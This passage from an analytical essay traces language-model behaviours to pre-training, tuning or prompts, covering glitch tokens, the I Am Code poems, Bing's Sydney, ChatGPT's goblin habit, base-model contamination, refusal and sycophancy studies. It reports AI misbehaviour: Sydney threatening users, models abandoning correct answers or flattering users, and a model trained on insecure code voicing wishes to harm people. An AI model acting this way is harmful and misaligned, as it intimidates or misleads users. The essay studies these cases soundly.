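These examples fit both accounts, because popular science writers say "our ancestors" and programmers on forums mention their laptops. Better evidence comes from training that changes behaviour in unrelated settings. A model trained to write insecure code may also start expressing a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code. According to the persona selection model, slipping flaws into someone's code suggests a malicious character, while supplying them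 on request suggests a helpful one. Resemblance to familiar text explains the result much less well, since a question about an AI's wishes looks nothing like a coding task.

Lu and colleagues found that a direction in models' internal activity separates the assistant persona from other characters, and that the same direction already exists in the base models. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the assistant end of this direction. According to a summary published by MATS, a research programme, post-training "only loosely tethers" models to this region. Claude's behaviour in the shop may have been another case of such drift, though nobody has reported measuring its internal activity during the episode.

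Marks and colleagues instead explain bizarre answers to altered riddles as a result of the underlying model's limited capabilities. They compare the model to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the error or not known any better, but in either case could still have been trying to write a believable character.

"Limited capabilities" isn't quite right for the riddles, because models often solve the same logic when it is worded differently. The comparison also makes the theory hard to refute. If human-like behaviour supports it and behaviour unlike any human's is treated as a failure of execution, few observations could count against it. Marks and colleagues do describe some that would at least limit it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip that would decide its next task. When heads led to a task it preferred,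 it gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Its base model usually stayed near 50 per cent for each across many versions of the test. The assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's voice, so tuning had done more than choose a character for one side of a conversation. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and expect that much larger amounts of post-training could weaken it.

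### When "it's just the base model" explains something

The plain reading, which traces an odd output to pre-training data, has the same weakness. The data include threats, apologies, jokes and confessions of every kind, so a reader can nearly always find a precedent afterwards. If Claude had claimed to be a ship's captain, for example, someone could have pointed to sea stories in the data.

Attributing a model's behaviour to familiar text explains it only if we identify the text and predict what would happen if it were rarer or the prompt resembled it less. Researchers have tested both predictions on riddles. Models did better when the setting changed, and worse on altered versions of the riddles they knew best. But familiarity explains only some of the failures, since o1 still failed 41 per cent of the trivial puzzles in their new setting.

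Nobody has published such a test for the shop. One could restart Claude many times from the messages of 31 March, with the correspondence rewritten as logs in half of the runs. If Claude claimed to be a person just as often in the runs with logs, the resemblance to business letters would not be the cause. A different experiment, based on the persona selection model, would be to train the assistant to describe itself accurately as an AI, using conversations unrelated to shops, and see whether the claims become rarer in the shop's emails.

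## Strange outputs read as messages: glitch tokens, dark poems and Bing's Sydney

Some language models have written about demons, suffering and revenge, and in 2022 and 2023 some readers took such text as a message from something inside the model. Three cases became well known: tokens that made GPT-3 behave erratically, a book of bleak poems by a base model, and threats Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to its users.

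### Tokens that models couldn't repeat

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying the token embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary as GPT-2 and GPT-3. A token's embedding is the list of numbers the model looks up when it reads that token. They kept finding the same odd strings near the centre of the set of embeddings, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " petertodd", each with a leading space.

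They then asked a tuned version of GPT-3, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and gave the ones it got wrong to ChatGPT, which also failed on 374 of them. Most of these were fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", but about 133 had stranger effects. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", and davinci-instruct-beta, when asked to repeat "StreamerBot", replied "You're a jerk."

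The cause lies mostly in how developers build a vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, the method used for GPT-2, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token, so a string gets its own token if it is common in the text used for this step. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards one comment at a time, and some members have posted tens of thousands of times. The text used to train the models probably contained far less text from this forum.

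Other glitch tokens are rare because they are in the vocabulary only as steps in building longer tokens. The vocabulary contains " practition", for example, but the software that splits text into tokens normally uses " practitioner" instead. In OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, " practition" appears as a separate token only 13 times, mostly in misspellings.

A token that hardly ever appears in training causes trouble both when the model reads it and when it should write it. To score token $i$ as the next one, the model multiplies its internal state $h$ by an output vector $u_i$. The gradient of the pre-training loss $L$ for that vector is

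$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $p_i$ is the token's predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the token really came next and 0 otherwise. Training moves $u_i$ in the opposite direction to the gradient. If the token never comes next, $y_i$ is always 0, so every update makes the token less likely, and the model learns almost never to write it.

A glitch token's input embedding, if stored separately from its output embedding, gets almost no training, because training updates it only when the token appears in the text. It stays close to its random starting point, and the rest of the network never learns to use it. (GPT-2 uses the same embedding for input and output, so there the output updates also change the input embedding.) A request to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" therefore gives the model an input it can't interpret and calls for an output it has been trained not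 to produce.

ChatGPT wrote almost mystical poems about " petertodd" until OpenAI changed it on 14 February 2023. Afterwards it wrote doggerel in praise of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer. Watkins thinks the software now split the name into " pet", "erto" and "dd", which are ordinary tokens. If so, the strangeness came from the single token that had represented the name, not from the name itself.

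### The " petertodd" completions

Watkins later studied this token in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*. When asked to repeat it "immediately!", davinci-instruct-beta had spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" letter by letter. Poems about it dealt with death, rage and the end of the world, and a smaller number dealt with love or heroism.

To look for a pattern, Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from various works was most closely related to " petertodd", typically running each prompt 250 times at a temperature of 0.7.

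| Source | Most common answer | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan (75) | Judas Iscariot (22) |
| *Harry Potter* | Voldemort (89) | Dumbledore (25) |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | Sauron (78) | Gollum (71) |
| *Doctor Who* | The Master (151) | The Doctor (55) |
| Hindu deities | Shiva (58) | Vishnu (48) |

Watkins concluded that the glitch token " petertodd" seemed to stand for a "Universal Antagonist". Another glitch token, " Leilan", appeared to be its opposite, a great mother goddess. Watkins also argued that machine learning theory might explain why the " petertodd" token caused erratic behaviour, but not why the behaviour took this form.

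That distinction is fair, since an untrained embedding explains the model's confusion better than its references to Satan. But the post gives no comparison figures for the character counts. Famous villains are prominent in these works, so a made-up name might also produce Voldemort quite often. Watkins did publish the full sets of completions, including some controls with random tokens, so readers don't have to rely on the quoted examples.

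The post does give comparisons for a different association. In text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, prompts about " petertodd" often led to text about AI. Watkins repeated them with "petertogg", a made-up name, and with " gmaxwell", a glitch token from another Bitcoin developer's username. The table shows the percentage of completions that mentioned AI.

| Prompt | petertodd | petertogg | gmaxwell |
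|---|---|---|---|
| Say something reassuring about it | about 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross it with language | about 35 | about 4 | 6 |
| Let it steer human civilisation | almost 60 | about 4 | about 4 |

This is good evidence that the association with AI was specific to the token. It doesn't show that the model was describing itself, though Watkins hints that it was by calling the model one of the "powerful AI systems" in question.

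There are three plausible sources for such themes. One is sparse data, which seems to explain much of " Leilan". Leilan is a dragon goddess in the Japanese mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*, and the text used to build the vocabulary included logs from the game. Tell Leilan is also an archaeological site in Syria, so the token probably appeared near discussions of Mesopotamian goddesses. A model with little other data about the token could combine the two. The wording of the prompt "Leilan is the archetype of" also favoured a mythical answer, and 93 per cent of text-davinci-003's 500 completions used the word "goddess".

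Another possibility is that the embedding for " petertodd", the numbers that represent it in the model, may have resembled the embedding for some other word. The model would then continue as if the prompt contained that word. Watkins saw many apparent substitutions of this kind. Of 2,000 poems that text-davinci-003 wrote when asked for one about " petertodd", 1,042 mentioned Leilan and only 12 mentioned " petertodd". Testing this explanation directly would require GPT-3's embeddings, which OpenAI hasn't released.

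The themes could also come from text about the real person. Greg Maxwell, whose username became the token " gmaxwell", commented that he and Todd had been abused on Reddit because of their work on Bitcoin. He suggested that OpenAI might have filtered out such comments after building the vocabulary. If some remained, the token could have acquired hostile associations. This is a guess, and the completions are not evidence of anything about Todd.

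The associations also changed between models. Text-davinci-003 compared " petertodd" to C-3PO and the wizard Prospero, and described it as a hero where davinci had described an anti-hero. Watkins attributes the reversal to RLHF. But text-davinci-003 belongs to the later GPT-3.5 series, so the two models differ in pre-training as well as tuning. Janus's comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002 had the same problem. A new pre-training run could easily give a barely trained token different associations.

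Some of the darkest text came from prompts that contained earlier odd completions. Watkins asked davinci what kind of astronomical object " petertodd" would be, and one continuation called it a "self-modifying loop". Watkins added that line to the prompt and sampled again, which reliably produced malevolent rants. The rants therefore partly reflect what Watkins had found interesting in the earlier output.

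### I Am Code

Selection had an even larger effect on *I Am Code* (2023), a book of poems generated by code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model. In 2022, the humorist Simon Rich and two friends, Brent Katz and Josh Morgenthau, got access to the model through a friend at OpenAI. They soon tired of poems in the style of famous writers and asked for poems in the model's own voice. In one of the resulting poems, an algorithm stretches out its limbs like a spider and says "I am alive. I think. I feel." In another, the speaker promises to delete humanity.

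The publisher, Hachette Book Group, presented the poems as testimony. On its page for *I Am Code* (2023), it calls them an autobiographical thriller by an AI and asks whether AI has a voice of its own. The Gist's podcast listing for *Artificial Intelligence Turns Suicidal And Possibly Genocidal* describes a program that "started voicing its desperation" and then its rage.

The prompts invited this kind of poem. According to This American Life's *That Other Guy*, the editors first supplied poems the model had written in the styles of poets they liked, then told it to write in its own voice about "its hardships, its joys, its existential concerns, and above all, its ambivalence" towards the human world it served. A good predictor would continue this prompt in the voice of an unhappy, ambivalent machine whether or not anything in the network resembled unhappiness.

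Fiction supplies plenty of material for such a character. The Kirkus review of *I AM CODE* says the poems sound exactly like what people since Philip K. Dick and Isaac Asimov have imagined robots would feel. Rich accepted that the model had probably learned this from science fiction.

The editors generated hundreds of poems a day and chose among them. PN Review's *Todo* (2024), an essay on AI and poetry, puts the total they filtered at tens of thousands. The book blog post *2024/070* (2024) notes that the editors say they didn't edit any of the poems. But they did tell the model which poems they liked best and asked for more like them.

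This feedback can change a collection quickly, even if the editors don't change a word and the model's weights stay the same. Suppose one poem in ten is dark, and the editors keep 30 per cent of the dark poems but only 3 per cent of the others. Dark poems then make up 53 per cent of the selection. If adding the selected poems to the prompt makes half of the new poems dark, the next selection will be 91 per cent dark.

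The editors recognised some of this themselves. They compared the model to a bucket of crabs and their poet to the one crab they had helped escape, and thought that rewarding cheerful poems might have led to a different book. They also prompted the model for "a cheerful, upbeat poem" by code-davinci-002 about humans. The poem's speaker first claimed to be a god with the power to end the world, then repeated "I am the God" indefinitely.

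Rich offered this poem as an answer to the charge that they had steered the model. It is some evidence that a darker voice came easily, but it is a single poem, and the prompt still named an AI as the author. The repetition also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that base models often fall into loops. Once a line has appeared several times, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation. Hachette Book Group's author page for the model, *code-davinci-002*, gives the usual temperature as 0.7, which makes loops more likely than at 1. Another poem consists largely of two lines, "my creator is dead" and "HELP ME", each repeated many times, which a reader may take as desperation when the model was stuck in a loop.

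The outputs also gave no consistent picture of their supposed author. PN Review found one poem whose speaker has feelings and another whose speaker can't feel. The editors interviewed the model before OpenAI withdrew it. One answer was that it had been discontinued because it became self-aware, and another was that it hoped the book would earn enough for some new shoes. It's hard to justify reading only the first answer as a message from the model.

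PN Review is right about the prompts but wrong to argue that language models average their training text and must therefore produce the least inventive poetry possible. A base model samples one continuation at a time, and an unusual prompt can lead to an unusual poem. It remains unclear how dark the unselected poems were, and whether the same prompt with a different narrator, such as a lighthouse keeper, would have produced equally miserable poems.

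### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its Bing search engine. It sometimes argued with users, declared love or made threats. *AI #1*, a newsletter issue that collected examples, begins with Marvin von Hagen, who had published Sydney's rules on Twitter. Sydney found the tweet and told von Hagen, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

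News coverage treated the chatbot as a person with grievances. Headlines listed in Gwern's *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* described it as having "had enough of its enemies" and being "in its feelings".

Gwern proposed a different explanation that month, arguing that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample conversations, without RLHF. Such a model learns to imitate dialogue, but it isn't rewarded for returning to a polite default. If a conversation turns into a quarrel, the most likely continuation is more quarrelling, and each hostile reply makes another more likely. Gwern later suggested that a strong base model draws firm conclusions from small cues, which could look like stubbornness.

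Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, described part of this process on Twitter. He said that in long conversations the model mixed up who had said what and continued the existing pattern, so an argument would probably go on. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to a few turns. Live web search may have made the problem worse, because a question about Sydney could bring articles about its threats into the prompt.

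None of this settles how Microsoft trained the model. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Sydney ran on GPT-4, as Gwern had guessed, but that doesn't show whether the model had RLHF. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without more training. Gwern took this as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, though it isn't clear from the passages Gwern quoted which kind of training was missing.

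Charles Duhigg then reported in the New Yorker, based largely on Microsoft sources, that the preparation had included RLHF. Gwern wrote, "I don't know how to reconcile this", and offered two possibilities. The sources might have mixed up the order of events and described RLHF that Microsoft added after the launch, or Microsoft might have used RLHF so badly that nobody noticed it. Gwern favoured the first explanation. In March, Parakhin mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which fits that explanation but could also fit RLHF before the launch.

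Sydney's behaviour is weak evidence about whether it went through RLHF. Janus had similarly tried to infer text-davinci-002's training from its behaviour, and wrongly concluded from its overconfidence that it was trained with RLHF. Gwern inferred that Sydney wasn't, partly from its repetitiveness, but another commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA weren't so repetitive, although neither had been through RLHF. Even if Gwern is right, Sydney was a tuned model rather than a base model, and SFT had left many of its pre-training habits in place.

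### How striking samples mislead

A rare output is almost certain to appear if people generate enough text. If a model produces something unsettling in 1 per cent of completions, a batch of 250 has about a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the unsettling completions are the ones people share. Parakhin reported that most Bing conversations lasted only one to three turns, whereas the famous ones were much longer. The screenshots were real but couldn't show how Sydney behaved in a typical conversation.

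Counting every output solves only part of the problem, because the prompt may produce the same theme whatever its subject. Watkins's results on AI are more convincing than the villain counts because they include figures for other names. A similar comparison for *I Am Code* would keep the request for hardships and existential concerns but change the narrator.

Even a theme that survives such a comparison may belong to a character. PN Review retells a joke about a programmer who amazes a journalist with a one-line program that prints "I am sentient". The output isn't evidence of sentience, because the program would print it whether or not it was sentient. Language models are far more complicated, but "I became self-aware" is likewise evidence of self-awareness only if a self-aware model would be more likely to write it than one that wasn't. When prompted about an AI facing shutdown, a model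 trained on a lot of fiction on the subject would probably write something similar in both cases. The persona selection model allows for a character with feelings, but the text would then express the character's feelings rather than report the network's.

### Faults that odd outputs revealed

Strange outputs are still worth investigating. The glitch tokens exposed a mismatch between the text used to build a vocabulary and the text used to train the model. People traced them to sources such as game logs and a Reddit leaderboard, which had unintentionally shaped the vocabulary.

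*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes tools that researchers have since built to find these tokens automatically. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of similar embeddings, GlitchProber for unusual activity in the model's middle layers, and GlitchMiner for tokens that make the model's next-token predictions especially uncertain. The problem persists, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights, much as Watkins thinks OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

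Sydney's threats were worth taking seriously too, whatever they expressed. They showed that the chatbot lost track of who was speaking in long conversations, a fault that Microsoft's testing had missed. A threat in a character's voice can also frighten a user, and a system that can send emails or run programs might also take actions that fit the character.

In the best-documented recent case, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward used in tuning. Without that explanation, one could have invented a story about the model's inner life or blamed fantasy novels in the pre-training data.

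OpenAI compared answers across ChatGPT's optional personalities. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the mentions had come from a general internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

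That didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of them rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the prompt asked for that personality. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Its explanation is that the reward made the words more common, some of the resulting outputs went into later SFT data, and the next model learned the habit from them.

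OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding assistant not to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported. There is strong evidence for the reward but less direct evidence for the spread through SFT data. If OpenAI's account is right, models trained entirely on the filtered data should mention goblins less often even without the instruction.

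## How to test whether a behaviour comes from pre-training, tuning or the prompt

OpenAI could trace the source of ChatGPT's goblins because it had the reward, the training data and every version of the model. Outsiders usually have only the tuned model and perhaps its base model. If they have both, they can look for the behaviour in each, but the comparison can mislead because many models released as "base" have already been trained on assistant transcripts or instruction data. Such a *contaminated base model* may refuse or apologise because its training data contains so many examples of assistants doing so.

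### How assistant text gets into base models

Assistant text gets into pre-training data in three main ways. People have posted ChatGPT's answers across the web since its release in November 2022, and newer crawls collect them. Developers use language models to write or rephrase pre-training text. Many also add instruction data (tasks with good responses) late in pre-training, in a phase often called mid-training.

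A reader commenting on *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the pre-training data for Alibaba's Qwen2 included synthetic text from earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". The reader added that Qwen2's base version follows a chat template reliably and does about as well as the tuned version on standard tests.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that all the Qwen2.5 base models work as chat models even without a template. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math had put a chat model's question-and-answer pairs into its pre-training data, and its base version did best on mathematics with no template. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 24.2 per cent with Qwen's own template and 7.9 per cent with the one used for DeepSeek's R1. Reinforcement learning that starts from the R1 template could therefore gain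 16 points just by returning the model to the score it gets with Qwen's template. Several of the reasoning experiments described earlier began with Qwen2.5 base models, so their starting scores didn't come from pure predictors of web text.

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) explains why developers add instruction data and written-out reasoning to base-model training. The Olmo developers trained an intermediate model on 100 billion tokens with and without these data, some of which GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had generated. Including the data raised every base-model score, and raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. When the developers left chat markers in the instruction data, the model wrote the markers into its answers, and its score on GSM8K fell from 49.4 per cent to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. They removed the markers and kept the data.

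A base model that never writes a chat marker may therefore still be contaminated, and Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3's stages may understate how much a clean base model differs from an assistant.

Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* states that most base releases "have some instruction data baked in". In early 2026, the American company released TrueBase, a checkpoint saved after 10 trillion tokens, which it says was trained without any. The ordinary base model from the same run continued to 17 trillion. Its model card, *Trinity-Large-Base*, describes it as "prior to any instruction tuning", which is true of the training stages but could easily mislead someone looking for a model trained without instruction data. According to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases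 that TrueBase skips.

Even TrueBase's training data includes machine-written text. Arcee's data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full run, and the two phases after TrueBase cover only 7 trillion tokens. If the run used all the synthetic text, at least a trillion tokens of it came before the TrueBase checkpoint.

Some developers deliberately include safety training in pre-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding safety reflections to the pre-training text. Attacks succeeded against the base model 9.9 per cent of the time without the reflections and 2.9 per cent with them, or 1.0 per cent in a second version. Finding such caution in a base model therefore shows that it came from pre-training, but not that it came from ordinary web text.

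### Refusal as a worked example

Kissane and colleagues tested whether models learn to refuse harmful requests only in post-training, as people often assume. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their tuned versions, and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The last row of the table shows a later check on Pythia 12B, an older open base model, reported in the discussion under the post.

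| Comparison | Refusals | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Base and tuned models, harmful requests | 48% and 90% | refusal first appears in post-training |
| Base models, harmful and harmless requests | 48% and 3% | base models decline everything equally |
| LLaMA 1, trained on text from before ChatGPT | about half | all base-model refusals copy ChatGPT |
| Pythia, plain prompt and description of an assistant | 13% and 100% | a base model has one fixed refusal rate |

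LLaMA 1 could have learned to refuse without seeing assistant transcripts, since people declined requests in writing long before ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its tuned version, Vicuna, were long and moralising. The two newer base models, Qwen and Gemma, often refused much as a chat assistant would. Internal measurements suggested that tuning strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma but added a different one in LLaMA 1.

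Contamination would produce this pattern, but a difference in ability might too. LLaMA 1 was the weakest of the three at writing and sometimes just repeated the request. Gemma 2's developers had also filtered unsafe text out of its pre-training data, which could make compliance rarer without adding any refusals. Three models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The Pythia result is a reason to be cautious about the 48 per cent figure. Adding a few sentences that described a helpful, polite assistant raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13 to 100 per cent without changing the weights. Some of those responses claimed not to understand the request, so one can't tell how much of the rise was a general tendency to decline without the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt. The 48 per cent figure is an average over three models with three prompt formats. *SafeEvo*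 (2026) reports rates of 15 to 48 per cent for the base models it tested.

### The dispute over sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested it with prompts in which a person described their background and opinions, then asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. Large models strongly preferred the answer that matched the person's view. The preference was already present without RLHF, and RLHF changed it little, so the team attributed it to the pre-trained models.

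*OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, reports a different result for OpenAI's models on one set of the same questions. The base models favoured the user's view slightly or not at all. In a first, quicker run, the average probability of the agreeing answer was 49 per cent for davinci and 57 per cent for code-davinci-002, both base models, but 95 per cent for text-davinci-002 and 93 per cent for text-davinci-003, both tuned. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with SFT rather than RLHF, so strong agreement didn't require RLHF.

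Readers suggested technical reasons for the conflict. Ethan Perez's team had counted how often the agreeing answer was more likely, while nostalgebraist averaged that answer's probability. A model that puts 51 per cent on the agreeing answer every time scores 100 per cent by the first method and 51 by the second. But when nostalgebraist counted questions too, the results hardly changed. Anthropic's prompt also ended with the words "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Adding them changed davinci's score from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent and davinci-002's from 53.5 to 52.6. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's starting model had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, but Perez said that it hadn't.

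None of these explanations worked, which leaves some difference between the two companies' base models, perhaps in their data.

Perez conceded that the paper's wording should perhaps have attributed the results to the pre-trained model together with the prompt. The labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" don't specify what sort of assistant is replying, so Perez described the test as measuring what fraction of the assistants simulated under one basic prompt show the behaviour.

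### Deferring to a claim and giving up an answer

Much of the later disagreement came from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated *deference*, where a model moves towards a claim in the prompt, from *capitulation*, where it drops its answer when the user objects. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions.

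Every base model deferred, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The released models ranked sources and wordings in nearly the same order. Capitulation mostly appeared after tuning. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested usually kept their correct answers, and every tuned model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest after SFT, and DPO reduced it.

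Counting changed answers can hide deference. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the one the user suggests. Yao and colleagues measured the model's lead before the suggestion, and how much of it the suggestion removed:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

A suggestion changes the model's answer only if its push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60 per cent and the suggested one 20 per cent, a log-probability gap of 1.1. Its tuned version gives them 97 and 1 per cent, a gap of 4.6. A push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's, even though it is the same size in both. In the experiments, tuning made the model's lead over its second choice 2 to 20 times as large. Tuned models therefore often changed fewer answers in this test even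 though they were no less open to influence.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three older tests at each stage of three open pipelines. These are the percentages of sycophantic responses for OLMo 3 7B.

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
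| Flatters or spares the user in giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training isn't the main cause, because SFT models already reached at least 92 per cent of the preference-trained models' scores. The conclusion is reasonable for these models, but the 92 per cent figure overstates the case for it. That figure comes from Tülu 3's opinion questions, where the base model scored 72.1, the SFT model 84.8 and the DPO model 92.0. The base model had already reached 78 per cent of the DPO model's score, and DPO supplied more than a third of the gain over the base model (7.2 of 19.9 points). Much of the SFT data also came from assistants that had already had preference training, so preferences may have influenced the SFT models indirectly.

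A base model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's objection, so the table's first row doesn't establish that it is the most sycophantic. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured how often a model changes its answer without an objection. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then added a user message that either disagreed with it or only mentioned looking at the question again that evening. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pre-training stage, the model dropped the verdict 46 per cent of the time after the neutral remark.

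Huang and Cai therefore subtracted the neutral rate from the rate under disagreement. For OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just as instruction data entered mid-training. This is the clearest evidence so far that contamination can change how a "base" model behaves in conversation. But Apertus, a Swiss model, also had instruction-like text in its pre-training data, and its difference stayed low until SFT.

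Across 30 model lineages, Huang and Cai usually found yielding before post-training. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but they counted only correct answers that the model had chosen, whereas Huang and Cai's models often had to defend a verdict they wouldn't have given.

### A testing procedure

The first step is to write down a prediction and the result that would refute it, which guards against explaining the result afterwards by finding a precedent in the training data. For example, one reader of Kissane and colleagues' post remarked that a base model would predict less scrupulous behaviour from a henchman than from an assistant. If refusals depend on the role named in the prompt, changing the label "Assistant" to "Henchman" should make them rarer. If several base models refuse just as often after the change, that explanation is wrong.

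The next step is to test a checkpoint from every stage, including one from before mid-training if it exists. Comparing only the first and last models can lead researchers to attribute one stage's effect to another, as in the text-davinci-002 case. A stage's apparent effect also depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. On the test of abandoning correct answers, SmolLM3 3B scored 65.9 per cent as a base model, 24.5 after mid-training and 53.4 after SFT. After SFT, the model was therefore less sycophantic than its base but more than twice as sycophantic as the mid-trained checkpoint. Stage comparisons show when a behaviour changed, but finding the ingredient responsible requires training copies of one checkpoint in ways that differ in a single respect.

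Use several framings of the prompt, and give both models both formats. Otherwise a difference in prompts can pass for a difference in weights. Let $R$ be the rate of the behaviour, with $B$ and $T$ for the base and tuned models and $p$ and $c$ for a plain prompt and a chat template. The usual comparison combines two changes:

$$R_{T,c} - R_{B,p} = (R_{T,c} - R_{B,c}) + (R_{B,c} - R_{B,p})$$

Suppose the base model refuses 13 per cent of requests with a plain prompt and 60 per cent with the template, while the tuned model refuses 40 per cent with a plain prompt and 90 per cent with the template. Of the 77-point difference between the lowest and highest rates, the template accounts for 47 points if it is added before tuning and 50 if it is added after. The template and tuning interact, so it is best to report all four rates. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint in both formats and found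 that the template neither created nor removed the behaviours they studied. Researchers should fix the set of framings beforehand, because anyone who tries enough of them will find one that produces almost any behaviour.

Sampling settings should match as well, or a difference in temperature may look like an effect of training. Even matched settings can distort the result. If a base model would refuse a certain request 40 per cent of the time and its tuned version 60 per cent, always taking the likelier option gives refusal rates of 0 and 100 per cent. Sampling both at a temperature of 1 gives the real rates.

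Researchers should report the distribution of outputs rather than a single output, and give a margin of error for each rate. If 48 of 100 requests produce a behaviour, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 58 per cent. When the answer is a single token, as in multiple-choice tests, researchers can read its probability directly and avoid sampling noise.

Control prompts help the researcher avoid attributing an effect to the supposed cause when any similar prompt would produce it. Harmless requests are the control for refusal, and the neutral remark is the control for sycophancy. Yao and colleagues also included a sentence that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B". It moved models at least half as far as a professor's statement that the answer was B, and sometimes just as far, so much of the apparent respect for expertise was the effect of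 seeing the letter.

Finally, testers need to decide what to do with unusable outputs. Base models ramble, and a scoring program may count nonsense as a behaviour. Yang and colleagues rescored one test using only the base models' coherent responses, and Yao and colleagues left OLMo 2's base model out of the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter. Filtering is also risky, because the coherent responses may be the ones in which a base model happened to write like an assistant. Reporting the share of outputs discarded, and the results with and without filtering, lets readers judge how much the filtering matters.

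### Comparing features inside the models

Behaviour can't show whether two models reach the same output in the same way. One method for looking inside is the *crosscoder*, a small network trained on the activations of both models as they read the same text. It learns a dictionary of features, ideally one per concept. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ for a given text, but a separate direction in each model:

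$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature's base-model direction has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers had taken such features to be concepts that tuning introduced.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many features that seem unique to the chat model are artefacts. The standard way of training crosscoders penalises long directions, so it can shrink a weak base-model direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature. It can also rebuild the base model's version of a concept from a combination of other features, which makes the chat model's version look unique.

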